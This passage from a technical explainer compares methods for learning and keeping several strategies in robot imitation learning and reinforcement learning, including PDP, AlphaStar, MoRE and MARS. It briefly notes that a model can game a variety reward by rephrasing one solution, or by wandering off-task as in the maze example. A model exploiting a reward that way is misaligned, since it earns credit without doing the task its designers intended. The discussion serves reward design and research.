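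Rewarding behaviours for being easy to tell apart can also produce useless variety. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) tested InfoGAIL in a simple maze where the demonstrators took different routes to the same goal. With a large weight on InfoGAIL's variety reward, the policy strayed from the demonstrations in arbitrary ways and often missed the goal.

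One remedy is to learn which situations and actions matter to the task, then limit how much the code can vary elsewhere, so that wandering off in a new direction earns little extra reward. On three simulated tasks, this method's error in producing new variations, such as speeds that no demonstrator had used, was on average 21% lower than that of four other methods.

### Finding another way when the usual one is blocked

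Separate categories let a user choose among known strategies but not intermediate ones. *From Noise to Control* introduces Parameterized Diffusion Policy (PDP), which gives a diffusion policy a continuous code instead of a category.

An encoder turns each demonstration into a code, which is a point in a space with only a few dimensions. Training pushes the distance between two codes towards a fixed multiple of the distance between the two demonstrated paths, so similar paths get similar codes. *Dynamic time warping* measures the distance between paths by lining up similar parts of the two movements, even if one person moved faster. The diffusion network learns to produce actions for a given situation and code.

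PDP can adapt to a new demonstration without changing the network. The encoder gives an initial code, and a short search adjusts that code until the policy's actions match the demonstration.

The researchers tested PDP in nine manipulation domains, including opening doors and drawers, moving blocks and picking up a cup. In some tests they blocked all but one of the demonstrated strategies, and in others they blocked them all. Every method received one successful demonstration for each changed scene. These are average success rates over four of the domains:

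| Policy | Original scenes | One strategy still possible | No demonstrated strategy possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| VQ-BeT | 64% | 66% | 62% |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 54% | 25% | 15% |
| Ordinary clone, fine-tuned on the new demonstration | 30% | 31% | 8% |

The diffusion policy was trained on data that included the strategy that was still possible, but when the researchers searched for starting noise that would make the policy use it, they rarely succeeded. A policy may therefore contain a useful alternative that is very hard to elicit when it is needed.

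VQ-BeT represents actions with a set of discrete codes, and it received points along the new path as goals. The researchers write that all the other methods failed when no demonstrated strategy was possible, but VQ-BeT succeeded in 100%, 76% and 70% of runs on three of the four tasks. It failed completely on the fourth, which was taking meat off a grill.

In further tests, PDP's success depended on how the codes were arranged. When the task was to close a drawer and every demonstrated path was blocked, PDP succeeded in every run. Its success rate fell to 11.7% without the constraint tying distances between codes to distances between paths, and to zero when each strategy had a separate label. When the task was to pick up a cup, the same changes reduced the success rate from 82.5% to 62.5% and zero, respectively.

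With a continuous code, there is also a risk that a value halfway between "left" and "right" could steer the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The new demonstration guards against this by showing a route that works, but someone must already have solved the problem to provide it. The experiment therefore shows that a user can steer PDP to a new path, but it doesn't show that the robot can find one by itself.

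### Keeping human strategies in play during reinforcement learning

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, used an explicit strategy input on a much larger scale. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to copy human players from 971,000 recorded games, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

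From each game, the researchers extracted a summary, *z*, of the player's strategy. It includes the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy received this summary along with everything it had observed. In 10% of cases they set *z* to zero, so the policy also learned to play without a given strategy.

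Ordinary reinforcement learning would have trouble discovering many of these strategies. A player who is good with ground units will usually do worse at first after switching to aircraft. The advantages of aircraft appear only after thousands of correct actions, so a program that explores at random would almost never reach them.

AlphaStar therefore continued to use human games during reinforcement learning. Training started from the cloned policy and applied a KL penalty for moving away from it. In some games, AlphaStar also received a summary of the strategy from a random human game and earned extra rewards for following it. One reward compared the order in which AlphaStar and the human built things, and another compared the overall sets of things they built.

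A bonus of this kind can keep both strategies at the obstacle. Suppose going left earns 0.80 and going right earns 0.85. Before each run, a program selects a side in the drivers' 60/40 proportions, and the policy earns an extra 0.10 for going that way. When the program selects "left", going left earns 0.90 and going right earns 0.85, so the best policy matches the selection. It goes left in 60% of runs and earns an average of 0.82 excluding the bonus, 0.03 less than if it always went right. After training, the user can avoid this loss by always selecting "right".

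Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed by adding one use of it at a time. They used a smaller version of training, with one map and one of the game's three races. Ratings are on an Elo scale, where a program that never acts has a rating of zero and the game's built-in Elite opponent has a rating of 603:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
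| Reinforcement learning starting from the copy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries | 1,540 |

The KL penalty added 380 points, enough to win about 83% of games against the version without it. The strategy summaries added another 140 points, enough to win about 64%. The researchers added the summaries last, so the table doesn't show how much the summaries would have helped without the penalty.

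These ratings measure playing strength, not how many strategies the agent kept. Variety in training was mainly a way to produce a stronger player. In its public games against people, AlphaStar played without a strategy summary, was free to choose its own approach, and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

In competitive games, varying a policy's strategy also helps because opponents can prepare for a predictable one. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices. This doesn't apply to the vehicle avoiding an obstacle, whose reward for going left doesn't depend on whether it went left yesterday. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, trained against a league of other programs, including some trained only to find its weaknesses.

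### Rewarding a varied set of answers

A language model often gets several attempts at a problem, and training can reward them as a group, for example by giving every answer a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. The model then gains little from repeating a method that another answer in the group uses.

This changes the best policy for the problems described earlier, where 60% require algebra and 40% require a table, and the model can't tell which is which. If the model uses algebra with probability *p*, its chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts is

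0.6[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] + 0.4[1 − *p*^*k*].

We can find the best *p* for different group sizes, assuming that the right method always works:

| What training rewards | Use of algebra | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct answer | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Any correct answer in a pair | 60% | 52% | 76% | 99.8% |
| Any correct answer in ten | 51% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

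The reward for groups of ten greatly improves pass@10 but lowers first-attempt accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Making the method an explicit input avoids this trade-off. Choosing algebra first and a table second solves 60% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within two. Random sampling does worse because it may try the same method twice. Wu and colleagues used this idea when they took half their samples from a model trained on one search method and half from a model trained on the other.

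A reward for variety, like inverse probability scaling, depends on what counts as a different answer. If every change of wording counts as different, a model can earn the reward by rephrasing a single solution, much as the policy in the maze earned its variety reward by wandering away from the goal.

### When one strategy is better

Some strategies complete the task but are still unacceptable. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learned from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife, and sometimes offers the handle and sometimes the blade. Both count as successful handovers, so neither a high success rate nor a close match to the demonstrations would reveal a problem.

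The obvious remedy is to remove the blade-first demonstrations and train again, but the original data may no longer be available. Wang and colleagues developed a method called MoRE (Mode Redirection) to change a policy that has already learned both strategies:

1. They collect examples with a label for each strategy. These can be demonstrations or the policy's own runs.
2. They train a classifier to recognise the strategy from the policy's internal features or predicted actions.
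3. They adjust the policy so that the classifier sees more of the acceptable strategies. At the same time, the policy continues to practise demonstrations of those strategies.
4. They discard the classifier, so the finished policy runs as fast as before.

The adjustment applies only while the classifier gives the unwanted strategy a probability below 50%. This limits the adjustment to the part of the task that the strategies share. Once the robot has committed to offering the blade, a sudden change is less likely to work and may spoil the movement.

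Across eight simulated and real tasks, MoRE raised the success rate by an average of 44 percentage points and came close to matching retraining on filtered data. Wang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the robot completed the task in an acceptable way, so a robot that always delivers the knife but offers the blade half the time scores 50%. Much of the gain could therefore come from changing which strategy the robot uses rather than making it more skilful.

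An average over eight tasks also doesn't show how often the robot still offers the blade, and even one blade-first handover in 20 would be too many. MoRE can remove only strategies that someone has noticed and labelled.

Using a single strategy also makes a robot easier to test. If a policy uses a dangerous strategy in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it never appears in 50 independent test runs. If the policy always does the same thing in the same situation, every run tests the behaviour that people will encounter, and people working nearby can learn what to expect.

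A policy that keeps only one strategy has no fallback. If something blocks the left side of the obstacle in 10% of runs, a policy that always goes left fails in 10%. A policy that ignores the blockage and chooses at random in the drivers' proportions fails in 6%. A policy that accepts a request for either side can avoid these failures if something detects the blockage in time. The alternative is worth keeping here even if it is slightly worse, as were some of the strategies that Immiscible Diffusion Policy restored. An unacceptable strategy, such as offering someone the blade, should not be kept even as a fallback.

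### Adding randomness only where there is a choice

Even a task with several good strategies may have long stretches where only one action is sensible. For example, a vehicle has to choose which side of an obstacle to pass, but on the narrow road leading up to it, random variation only makes the steering harder to learn. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reduces the randomness in those stretches.

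An ordinary flow policy starts every prediction from pure noise. MARS (Modality-Adaptive Robot Sampling) starts from

(1 − *w*) × recent actions + *w* × noise,

where a small network predicts *w* for each part of the action. With *w* near 0, the policy mostly continues from what the robot was just doing. With *w* near 1, different noise can lead to different strategies. The policy also takes fewer steps to generate an action when *w* is small.

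To learn where noise is useful, MARS finds moments in the recordings when the robot had been moving similarly. If the actions that followed differ widely, training penalises too little variation in the policy's starting points. Otherwise, the rest of the loss pushes *w* towards zero.

Jia and colleagues report that MARS raised the average success rate by 16.67% compared with an ordinary flow policy on four real-robot tasks, including picking up a cup by its handle or rim. MARS took about 5 milliseconds to produce an action, compared with 28 for the flow policy. A deterministic policy took about 3 milliseconds but always used one strategy. MARS kept a balance between strategies at least comparable to the flow policy's. Each policy had only ten trials on two of the tasks, including the cup task, so the differences in success on those two are uncertain.

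Another of their experiments shows that training for accuracy can reduce variety. In a simulated navigation task with four valid passages, an ordinary flow policy used them 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 runs. When the researchers added a penalty for the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. MARS therefore weakens that penalty wherever *w* is high.

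Comparing recorded moments can't always identify a real choice. The comparison matches moments by the robot's recent movements, so two operators in matched moments may act differently because the cup is in a different place. Mistakes and differences in skill also make the actions vary. MARS may then add noise when only one action is right.
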